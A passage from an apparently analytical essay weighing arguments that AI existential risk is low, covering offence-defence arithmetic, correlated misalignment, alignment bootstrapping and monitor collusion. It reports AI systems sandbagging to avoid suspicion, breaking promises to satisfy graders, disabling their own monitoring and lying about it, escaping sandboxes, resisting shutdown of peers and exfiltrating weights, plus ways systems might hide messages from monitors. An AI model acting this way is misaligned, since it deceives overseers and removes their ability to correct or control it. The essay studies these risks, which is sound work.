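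Low estimates also often rest on an unstated assumption that there is no cheap means of mass destruction. Barak and Karnofsky do state it. Karnofsky relies on the historical record, while Barak rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that civilisation is almost certain to be devastated at some level of technology unless governance changes greatly.

The premise about attack is the easiest to overlook because discussions of attackers and defenders take it for granted. Barak sets aside mass surveillance and stronger authoritarian governments as problems that technical measures alone cannot solve. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss harms without an attacker, such as the decline of the free press and the concentration of power, and consider them very serious but unlikely to be existential. Anyone who counts a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe needs an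 argument about whether it could happen without an attack.

The argument needs all five premises, so moderate confidence in each is not enough. Suppose someone gives each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. In the other 41 per cent of cases, the argument gives no reason to expect low risk. Humanity might still survive for other reasons, so the risk of catastrophe could be lower than 41 per cent. But for the total risk to be 3 per cent, catastrophe would have to follow in only about 7 per cent of those cases. Someone with no other grounds for optimism would need to be about 99.4 per cent sure of each premise to reach the same total.

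### How many defenders there really are

Simple arithmetic shows how the first four premises fit together. Let m be the share of all compute that misaligned systems use, and assume that they devote all of it to attack. Aligned systems use the remaining 1 − m. If they spend a fraction d of that on defence, the defenders have d(1 − m) units for every m units on the attacking side. With r as the required defence ratio, defence holds when

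d(1 − m) / m > r

Suppose that misaligned systems use 2 per cent of compute and that aligned systems use the rest, spending 10 per cent of their share on defence. All numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Aligned systems have 49 times as much compute as misaligned ones, but they use most of it for other work, such as accounting, film production and drug research. The ratio of defensive compute to misaligned compute is therefore 0.1 × 0.98 / 0.02, or 4.9 to 1. That is enough if defence requires a ratio of 3 to 1, but not if it requires 10 to 1. Aligned systems have 98 per cent of the compute in both cases, so the fact that most systems are aligned does not by itself mean that defenders dominate.

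Small changes in the misaligned share of compute matter a great deal. If it rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the advantage falls to 2.4 to 1, and defence fails even when the required ratio is only 3 to 1. The share of compute that aligned systems spend on defence matters as much. If 20 per cent of compute is misaligned but aligned systems spend 80 per cent of theirs on defence, the advantage is 3.2 to 1, higher than in the case with 4 per cent misaligned.

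The inequality also determines which ratios defence cannot reach. If 2 per cent of compute is misaligned, the largest possible advantage is 49 to 1, and reaching it would take every aligned system. Defence would therefore fail against a weapon that required 50 units of defence for each unit of attack. In the vaccine example, the ratio of defence to attack spending was 10,000 to 1. If the same ratio applied to compute and a tenth of aligned compute went to defence, misaligned systems would have to be limited to about one part in 100,000 of total compute.

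This calculation omits several factors that could help either side. Some misaligned systems might not try to attack anyone, which would help the defence. But people can use obedient systems to attack. If 1 per cent of aligned compute went to criminals or hostile states in the first example, the advantage would fall from 4.9 to 3.3. Safety measures might also make aligned systems less capable. If those systems got only 60 per cent as much out of each unit of compute, the advantage would fall from 4.9 to 2.9, just below a required ratio of 3.

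Like any cost ratio, the inequality leaves out how many people die before the defence works. The balance may also shift from year to year. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to improve safety at some times and increase danger at others, as new capabilities appear that existing safeguards were not built for. They argue that over a long enough period, a series of short dangerous intervals could destroy humanity even if the defenders are ahead most of the time. This matters less for a forecast to 2070 than for one that covers a thousand years.

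### Why one aligned project may not be enough

If attack is much easier than defence, a company that aligns its own AI has not made the world safe. If there are many developers, another one may fail by accident or build a dangerous system on purpose. Suppose 20 projects can build AI that could take over, and each has a 95 per cent chance of aligning it. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one fails. The 19 or so aligned systems then have to stop the misaligned one, which they cannot do if attack is much easier than defence.

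A researcher who claims that alignment work reduces existential risk is therefore usually assuming that an aligned AI could stop a misaligned one. The claim can avoid this assumption if something else keeps dangerous systems from being built or used. The first project might become powerful enough to block all the others, though doing so would be illegal and obviously dangerous in itself. Governments might agree to prevent unsafe projects from starting, or rival states might sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Someone whose optimism depends on letting many developers compete cannot rely on any of these.

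### Layers of protection

Humanity may have protections other than defence. Cappelen and colleagues treat the four routes to survival described earlier as layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The table gives their worked examples. Each percentage is the chance that a layer saves humanity if the layers to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Science stalls | Humanity bans powerful AI | AI has harmless goals | People detect and disable dangerous AI | Risk of destruction |
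|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Most hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Most hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent, though their examples are not forecasts. They point out that even someone who is 80 per cent sure that science or a ban will stop powerful AI must give alignment and oversight together a 75 per cent chance of success to keep the risk to 5 per cent. Keeping it to 3 per cent requires an 85 per cent chance.

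Multiplying the layers' chances of failure gives the correct risk only if each layer's chance is estimated for futures in which the earlier layers have already failed. It is easy to use each layer's general failure rate by mistake. Suppose alignment fails in 20 per cent of possible futures and defence also fails in 20 per cent. If the failures are independent, both occur in 4 per cent. But if the defenders are AI systems, defence may fail in exactly the futures in which alignment fails. The risk is then 20 per cent, five times as high, although each layer is as reliable on average as before.

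Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies this objection to the moderate optimist. The best way to oversee very powerful AI is probably to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi assumes that such methods account for half of the 50 per cent chance that oversight succeeds. Once alignment has failed, they are useless, so the chance falls to 25 per cent and the risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. If some of the remaining methods amount to a ban on powerful AI, which has also failed by this stage, the risk rises to 10.4 per cent.

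The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. Grossi splits the probabilities equally for lack of better information, and admits that this method is controversial. The claim that overseers using AI have no chance once alignment has failed is also too strong, because the newest systems might be misaligned while older, weaker ones remained trustworthy enough to watch them. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues note that researchers are already working on ways for weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones.

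Safeguards within a single layer can also fail together. OpenAI lists defence in depth, the use of several overlapping safeguards, among its core safety principles. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that this is better than relying on one technique, but the benefit depends on the techniques failing in different circumstances. If the same deceptive behaviour can get past all of them, using several may offer little more protection than using one.

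Leaving out a layer, by contrast, makes the estimate of risk too high. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues neglect futures with many superhuman AI systems, none strong enough to defeat the rest. No single person has destroyed humanity, partly because nobody has the power and large groups find it hard to coordinate on such a plan. The same might be true of AI systems, even misaligned ones. Dung therefore regards the four-layer calculation as an upper limit on the risk. However, if people survived only because rival misaligned systems kept one another in check, they could still have lost control of their future for good, which would hardly count as success.

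Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth route to survival if aligned systems restrain misaligned ones, and offer a simple model of why it might be safer than a single superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligent system has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 60 per cent chance of survival. If there are many, about 60 per cent of them will be aligned, and bargaining might leave people and their allies with about 60 per cent of the world's resources, which most people would prefer to a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

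The model fails if the systems fight instead of bargaining, if misaligned systems can easily destroy humanity despite opposition, or if making systems safe leaves them weaker than misaligned ones. It also assumes that systems turn out aligned or misaligned independently of one another. If every developer used the same flawed training method, a 60 per cent chance of alignment could mean a 60 per cent chance that all the systems are aligned and a 40 per cent chance that none is.

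Adding layers greatly lowers the risk estimate. A fifth layer with a 50 per cent chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent, close to the threshold for a low estimate. Grossi shows that if this extra layer contained four separate routes to survival, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the risk would fall to 0.39 per cent. The estimate falls in this example without any new information about AI. The lower figure is justified only by evidence that each added layer would still work after all the others had failed.

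## Will most powerful AI systems be aligned?

The defence argument starts from the premise that aligned systems will outweigh misaligned ones. Whether most powerful systems will be aligned can depend on whether "most" refers to models, running copies, compute or ability.

A model is one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a company can run many copies of it at once. Suppose the world has ten models. Eight are aligned, and companies run 100,000 copies of them in total, each using 2 units of compute. The ninth is misaligned and has 900,000 copies, each using 0.1 units. The tenth, also misaligned, is the most capable and has 1,000 copies, each using 10 units.

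| What is counted | Aligned share |
|---|---|
| Models | 80% |
| Running copies | 10% |
| Compute | 67% |
| The most capable model | None |

As described earlier, Boaz Barak weighs AI systems by their share of compute. This makes sense where many weaker systems can do the work of a stronger one, as when more copies can search more software for flaws. But if the tenth model can design something the others cannot understand, its 3 per cent share of compute greatly understates its importance.

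Barak also thinks a bare majority is not enough. Replying to a critic of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he compared the dominance he had in mind to that of the United States over North Korea, not over Russia.

### Belrose and Pope's case for easy alignment

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whose risk estimate of about 1 per cent depends mostly on this premise, argue that AI systems are easier to control than people. Parents and police can only respond to what a person visibly does, while AI developers can read and change every weight in a network. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which works out how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Belrose and Pope think this makes a secret aim unlikely, because training would tend to overwrite any part of the network that did not help with the task. Developers can also run thousands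 of experiments on a system and reset its memory after each one.

The training data should also help with alignment. Human writing is full of moral judgements, so a language model learns what people approve of long before it can do much harm.

But knowing what people value is different from acting on it. Gradient descent corrects only the errors that affect the score, so if a network with the goal of helping and a network with the goal of scoring well get the same score, training won't favour the first. Developers could look inside the networks to tell them apart, but Steve Byrnes, in a reply to Belrose and Pope, thought it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". One reader of the reply expected good tools for this in less than a decade.

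Byrnes also questioned how long experimental results would stay valid. A person can come up with a new idea just by lying in bed and thinking. An AI that kept learning in this way would no longer be quite the system its developers had tested. Belrose answered that developers could let the AI learn during the experiments. That should catch changes over days or weeks, but Byrnes was more concerned about how a system's values might change over years of work.

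### Using AI to align its successors

Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, develops this idea in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. As Clymer reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly worry that developers can train AI only on tasks they can grade, in situations where it cannot cause a disaster. A much more powerful system would have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it.

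Clymer thinks obedience might carry over to these new situations. Models that learn to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them in other languages and in programming. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with humans, who evolved to reproduce and then invented condoms. Clymer replies that most people still want children, and usually want their own rather than those of a genetically superior sperm donor.

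Developers may not need to trust the first systems with everything. Clymer describes a demanding standard called the "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could rule the world itself. Many decent people would fail this test, and Clymer recalls a kind college friend who said he would kill everyone to make room for computing matter that experienced maximum pleasure.

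The first systems could meet a much lower standard. Suppose an AI reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and people can still check its work. Developers could ask it to build a successor that they can trust with 24-month tasks. That successor could build another that they can trust with leadership and diplomacy. Each AI could train its more capable successor on historical forecasting questions while withholding the answers. At each step, the overseer would be only slightly less capable than the system it was checking.

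Several readers objected that this assumes the hardest part is already done. One noted that Claude, Anthropic's model, still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Software can check whether a model has altered a test, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight. Clymer answered that humans only need to align a system not much smarter than themselves, and that its successors can do the remaining alignment work.

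The process could still fail at any step. If each handover has a 97 per cent chance of preserving alignment, and failures are independent and permanent, the chance that alignment lasts through ten handovers is 74 per cent. Clymer hopes that partly aligned systems will instead correct their own faults and make each successor more obedient, but doesn't claim that this is likely. Clymer concludes that the arguments in the book are compatible with a chance of AI takeover between 10 and 90 per cent. Even 10 per cent is too high for a low estimate of existential risk, unless something else would prevent a catastrophe after a takeover.

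### What markets reward

Barak regards alignment as one of an AI system's capabilities. In the comments on his essay, he writes that being able to design a chemical weapon half the time is a capability, and so is being 99.999 per cent reliable in obeying an instruction never to design one. A company that gives an AI agent access to its bank account needs the agent to be reliable, so a misaligned agent is less useful. Barak therefore expects companies to spend more on alignment as the stakes rise, though he doubts they will do so quickly enough without deliberate effort.

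However, customers can reward only the alignment they can see. An agent that behaves well in every test and in ordinary use looks just as useful as an aligned one, even if it would behave differently once it was sure nobody could stop it. Barak agrees that it is very important to prevent systems from following their instructions only during testing.

Barak also discussed detection with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely when it may be misaligned. Greenblatt thought that catching an AI scheming would be valuable mainly because the evidence might change what organisations do. Barak replied that some detection would always be necessary in a world where a fraction of systems, "hopefully very small", were misaligned. That is a good reason to build monitoring, but it assumes that the fraction will be small.

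In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) agrees that markets reward alignment, but thinks this makes the world more dangerous. His example is training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots. That helped it become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history and set off a race to build superintelligence. Companies have a commercial reason to make their products safe enough for customers to accept, but much less reason to pay for safeguards against what other people do with similar technology.

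### Unrestricted systems

Nielsen also argues that unrestricted systems are intrinsically easier to build than aligned ones. The aim of understanding reality as deeply as possible is simple, and a system's success can be tested against reality. Restrictions depend on social agreement about which knowledge is too dangerous to share and who should decide. Armed forces, open-source developers and people who value truth above all will want different restrictions. Techniques for making a model safe can also help people make a less safe one.

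Removing an AI model's restrictions can be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent. Nielsen concludes that even if one developer aligns its systems, others will build systems that serve conflicting aims, unless a single organisation gains total dominance or governance improves greatly.

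The argument applies better to misuse than to AI systems with aims of their own. A terrorist who wants a weapon needs an AI that follows their instructions, and making it do so is itself an alignment problem. Barak accepts that somebody could instruct an AI to do as much harm as possible, but hopes that organisations answerable to the public will control most of the compute.

Even if safeguards are cheap to remove, hostile actors won't necessarily control a large share of compute, because a small group that strips the restrictions from a model still has to pay for the computers that run it. This limits what the group can do where the outcome depends on compute, but offers less protection against a weapon that can be built with only a few good answers from the model. Armed forces are less constrained because they can afford both the models and the computers.

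### When failures are shared

Thousands of AI agents may have identical weights, whereas human criminals differ from one another. One commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argued that this makes the comparison with human society misleading, and that if alignment fails, AI systems from different developers will be misaligned for the same reason. Another replied that systems from one company would probably have similar values, but that those from different companies would have very different values.

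Misalignment is correlated when many systems share it because they have the same weights, training method or flaw. This correlation changes what an average rate of misalignment means. Suppose each system has a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned, aligned systems spend 10 per cent of their compute on defence, and defenders need a 3 to 1 advantage. By the earlier inequality, defence fails if misaligned systems have more than about 3.2 per cent of all compute. The table assumes that all systems are the same size.

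| How systems fail | Misaligned share | Chance that defence fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 systems fail independently | Close to 2% | Almost zero |
| Four equal developers; all of a developer's systems fail together | Usually 0, sometimes 25% or more | 7.8% |
| Every system has the same possible flaw | 0 or 100% | 2% |

The average misaligned share is 2 per cent in every row, but only the first row resembles a society with a few criminals. With several independent developers, a failure somewhere is more likely. If one of the four fails, the other three have at most a 3 to 1 advantage, even if they put all their compute into defence. With a single shared flaw, failure is less likely, but when it happens no aligned systems are left to help. An estimate that "98 per cent of systems will be aligned" is therefore of little use for judging safety without some idea of how likely systems are to fail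 together.

### A test for reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning might give many systems the same flaw. A program called a grader scores the model's work, and the model may learn to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader gives its highest scores to what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that is trying to do what they want.

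The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other learned the reverse. The researchers counted it as evidence of reward-seeking if both copies followed the grader's supposed preference. They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified that authority.

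They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Preferences between two authorities other than the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

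A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Even before it read any invented documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

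These frequencies are high, but they come from short artificial tasks and from versions of o3 without safety training, so they are not estimates for the product OpenAI released. The harm was also minor. A desire for high scores is much less dangerous than a desire to take over, at least while people control the scoring. The danger is that a model's good behaviour depends on its belief about what someone is checking. If every copy of a model has that disposition, a change in oversight could make them all misbehave at once.

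The evidence on whether different developers' models share the flaw is mixed. Højmark and colleagues collect signs of it in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was thinking about grading when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Mythos Preview once obtained answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

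Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat. On one measure, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project done during a training course, vigji (2026) did not reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result might just mean the documents had not worked. Still, the differences between models suggest that reinforcement learning produces more reward-seeking in some than in others.

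### How traits spread in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general account of why training makes some traits more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood developed a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures involved and tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

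If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them earns a reward in 1 per cent of the training, but a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn one in all of it. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking can similarly start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. Developers want varied training because it makes models more useful, so this pressure could affect many models at the same time.

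Traits can also spread quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become, based on its frequency before reinforcement learning and how much extra reward it earns. If a behaviour appeared in one answer in 1,000 and its odds doubled every 100 rounds of training, it would appear in about half of all answers after 1,000 rounds. A test before reinforcement learning could therefore miss a trait that later became common. The report compares its predictions of bad behaviour with what a grader detected, so the comparison cannot show how well the method works for behaviour that graders miss.

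The same process can spread good behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations, and the models improved on most of more than 50 other tests of alignment and good behaviour. This is direct evidence for the optimists, because the improvement extended beyond the training situations. However, OpenAI also reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluations, so the better scores could come from better values, better recognition of tests, or both.

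None of these studies measures how often a superintelligent system would be misaligned. They give reasons to expect some failures to be common within a model and perhaps across developers, but they don't show that such failures must lead to attempts to seize power. Stronger systems might understand their instructions better, but they might also be better at recognising tests and hiding what they were doing.

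### Incidents and current risk

AI agents have also misbehaved outside controlled studies. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age (2026) in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

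*Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the sandbox escape mentioned earlier. In July, during a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the agent's usual restrictions for the test. Because the agent was pursuing its assigned hacking task, the case is better evidence of weak containment and harmful persistence than of a hidden goal of gaining power.

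On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Calculating a rate from nineteen cases requires knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents went unnoticed. Even a low rate per task would not show that most systems were aligned. A model that misbehaves once in ten million tasks uses the same weights for all of them, and every copy may misbehave in the same circumstances. The known incidents did limited damage, but two agents weakened their monitoring in similar ways, which at least hints at a shared cause.

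Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The evaluation organisation METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and lacked confidence that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Unpublished examples also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

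METR's judgement is reassuring about the models it considered, but it gives little support to the premise that most powerful systems will be aligned. Limited ability can keep a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe today, but that protection doesn't apply to systems powerful enough to cause one.

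## Would aligned systems be able and permitted to defend?

An aligned system does what its legitimate overseers intend, and most overseers will want it for work other than defence, such as designing drugs or answering customers' letters. It will protect strangers from a misaligned system only if somebody directs it to, the law permits this and the system can act in time. People would also need AI systems to monitor one another, and the monitors might side with a misaligned system.

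### What the law allows

In their 2025 study of the offence-defence balance for the Existential Risks Observatory, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin point out that an AI which obeys its owner must also obey the law, because the owner is liable for what it does. A misaligned system has no such limit, so it can copy itself onto any server it hacks, and steal money to hire people. Barten and Martin suggest that the law may not allow the defence Yann LeCun envisages, in which a good AI stops a bad one.

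Societies already have several kinds of organisation for fighting dangerous people. Barten and Martin consider five forms that a defensive AI could take.

| Form | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protects its clients' own systems | Can do little outside its clients' servers |
| Police | Wider powers at home | Must wait for a crime; no power abroad |
| Army | Can act abroad, whatever the adversary's laws | Must follow the law of war; usually cannot act against its own citizens; may start a war |
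| Security service | Secret operations at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Discovery could lead to conflict |
| Sovereign: runs the state or closely advises its leader | Anything the constitution permits | May need a democratic mandate, which voters might refuse |

Suppose a misaligned system rents servers in one country and pays people in another to buy laboratory equipment. A security company can block the system's traffic to the company's clients but cannot switch off the servers. Police in the second country can do nothing until somebody commits a crime, and then they need the first country's help to reach the servers. An army could bomb the data centre, but that could start a war.

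Whether others may stop an attacking AI depends largely on its owner. A company that had lost control of its AI would presumably let others stop it. But an owner might think the AI was harmless, or might want it to take over, believing it would run the world better. Barten and Martin think that in those cases perhaps only the police could intervene, and only after the AI had broken a law. The police would have no grounds to act against a system that gained power entirely through legal persuasion.

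Lawmakers could give defensive AI wider powers. Barten and Martin warn that such powers might themselves be dangerous, and that laws granting them would be hard to pass while the public does not understand the risk. A defensive AI that ignored the law would cause a backlash, possibly so large that the AI could continue defending only by taking over the world. Governments can already block a dangerous project before release if they have political support, and without that support a law-abiding AI could not block it either.

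Lawful defenders do have advantages. They can raise money openly, employ people, broadcast warnings and work with the authorities, and the public is more likely to believe them. Barten and Martin illustrate this with an invented logistics AI that secretly aims to secure control of a network. It hides spare copies of itself in secondary systems and exploits small security flaws to get into the control systems of partner warehouses. Security software detects unusual traffic, a separate monitor finds that the AI is using too much computing power, and human operators cut off its servers. The defenders do all this legally, but the example assumes that the operators cooperate and that the AI moves slowly enough for several organisations to agree on a plan.

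The law seriously restricts chasing an attacker across other people's computers, but it barely restricts repairing software or making vaccines. Barten and Martin leave the overall balance undecided. Their account of police and army powers is very general, and a lawyer would want to check it country by country. They state that they wrote the study with AI help and significant human work. When a reader complained, they replied that about half the text had no AI assistance and that they vouched for all of it.

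### What owners would choose to do

A company that used its AI to protect the whole world would pay the full cost, while its competitors shared the benefit. One commenter on an essay by the AI safety researcher Seth Herd also predicted that AI companies would not block dangerous rivals, because doing so would be risky, "probably illegal" and none of their business.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steve Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that controlling AI is technically easy, but still expects a takeover because some people won't use the controls. Somebody who badly wants to win a war or get rich may decide that the best way is to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Others may think it wrong to build minds that exist only to serve, or trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or just want to see what happens. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable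 AI to escape human control permanently if its desire for some outcome is stronger than its habit of obedience.

The world would then contain both well-supervised systems and ruthless ones, and the outcome would depend on regulation and the offence-defence balance. Byrnes leans towards pessimism but calls the question very uncertain. He is more confident that nobody who thinks carefully about it could put the chance that a catastrophic AI takeover will ever happen as low as Belrose and Pope's 1 per cent. This claim is easier to defend with no end date than it would be for the next 50 years, though Belrose and Pope gave no end date either.

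One reader of Byrnes's reply asked for any argument that the risk is as low as 1 per cent, even assuming alignment is easy. Another suggested that an aligned superintelligence could work out from ordinary data who was building a rival, then persuade them to stop or to align it. The first reader thought it odd to call human supervision of AI projects authoritarian but welcome a machine that could see everyone's data. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with letting anyone run a powerful open model. It might work, but it needs one system to be far more powerful than the others, whereas Barak's argument relies on many actors keeping one another in check.

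Herd is more worried about obedient systems than rebellious ones. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd expects developers to align the first human-level AI systems to the orders of particular people, since this is easier than aligning them to humanity's values and suits those in charge. The first owner could try to stop anyone else from building such a system. If progress is fairly gradual, however, that would take sabotage and elaborate surveillance, which might fail or provoke a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try. The number of owners would then grow until one of them told an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. That AI could build factories underground or far from Earth and keep developing weapons until it had one that would work. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably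 wins.

The more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one will order a takeover. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of doing so, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt in 50 years is 36 per cent with nine owners and over 99 per cent with 100. These figures are illustrative and include failed attempts.

Readers raised several objections to Herd's argument:

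- If the first attack wins, the first owner could have stopped all the others, so doing that cannot be as hard as Herd says. The answer in the thread was that an attack can succeed and still be very bloody. Decent owners may keep putting it off until the worst one acts.
- Every owner would have superhuman advice. If a race to attack first would obviously end in disaster, the AI systems could warn their owners and look for a cooperative way out.
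- Outside biotechnology, attack may not have such a large advantage. Defenders can build self-replicating factories too. Herd replied that the worst owner would be the first to go all out, while better people would hesitate to turn the Moon into an arms factory.

Herd also mentions, as a reason for hope, that the nuclear powers have so far survived a similar standoff. But there are only nine of them. After the discussion, Herd still thought that a handful of governments with superintelligent systems could coexist for a while but not indefinitely, and hoped they would agree to stop anyone else from building one.

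The secret build-up is the weakest part of the argument. A ruthless owner who begins with a small share of the world's computing power has to overtake everyone else before they notice. Defenders who are slow to mobilise can still win if they discover the factories early, so much depends on surveillance, and AI systems would have to do most of it.

### Would AI systems watching one another collude?

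People cannot read everything that millions of AI agents write, so other AI systems will have to do most of the checking. If those systems cover for the ones they are checking, adding more checkers won't help.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can get reliable work out of systems they do not trust. In his proposal, several models compete to propose plans, and people choose one with advice from other models that compete to find faults. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, and separate systems report on the results. Collusion gets harder as the participants become more numerous and more varied in their training and aims, especially if a single defector can expose the rest. Developers can also restrict which systems communicate, give them one-off tasks and tell each system only what its task requires.

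Suppose a model hides a flaw in a security update and ten critics examine the update separately. If each critic has an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting the flaw, the chance that none does is under 3 per cent. If the critics are copies of one model, they may all behave alike, and the chance could be as high as 70 per cent. This is another example of correlated misalignment, and Drexler accepts that designers should often count several copies as a single source.

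Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, not that companies would pay for them. He also thinks that aligning AI would not be enough for safety, because careless or malicious people will deploy it too, and that the world therefore needs a stable defence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that twenty systems much cleverer than people, all of which would gain by cooperating, will find a way to cooperate that their designers never thought of. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes how they might do it. Superintelligent systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and keep to a bargain without communicating. They could agree to build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their aims, and inspect its design to make sure none of them had cheated. They could also hide messages in the phrasing of ordinary text. People could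 not join these bargains, because they can neither predict the systems nor check the design. The essay compares people to a tribe trying to play two colonial powers off against each other, when the colonisers understand one another far better than the tribe understands either.

A commenter on the essay replied that rival colonisers mostly fought each other, and that some Native American nations did much better than others partly because of the allies they chose. Misaligned systems would likewise have conflicting aims, so partly aligned ones might side with people against a shaky alliance of the rest. Another commenter thought the whole scenario rested on a misunderstanding of how companies run software. A model might check a hospital patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, the strength of a building, with no memory of the first task and no information about who had sent either.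 That is accurate for a system answering single questions, but less so for agents that work on one task for hours and can leave notes for each other.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), imagines an AI that wants to make sugar crystals and another that wants to make protein crystals, each of which might get a better deal from people than from the other. He adds that a revolt by millions of systems would take a lot of discussion, which people could intercept. He is more concerned about copies. Training a model costs so much more than running it that anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford to run hundreds of millions of copies, all communicating at inhuman speed.

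Experiments give little reason to expect current models to inform on one another by default. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that every model tested, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers, sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. The models made deliberate errors, disabled shutdown procedures, pretended to be aligned and copied model weights out of their permitted location. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers tentatively suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either tendency could make an AI a poor guard against other AIs, even if it did not seek power itself.

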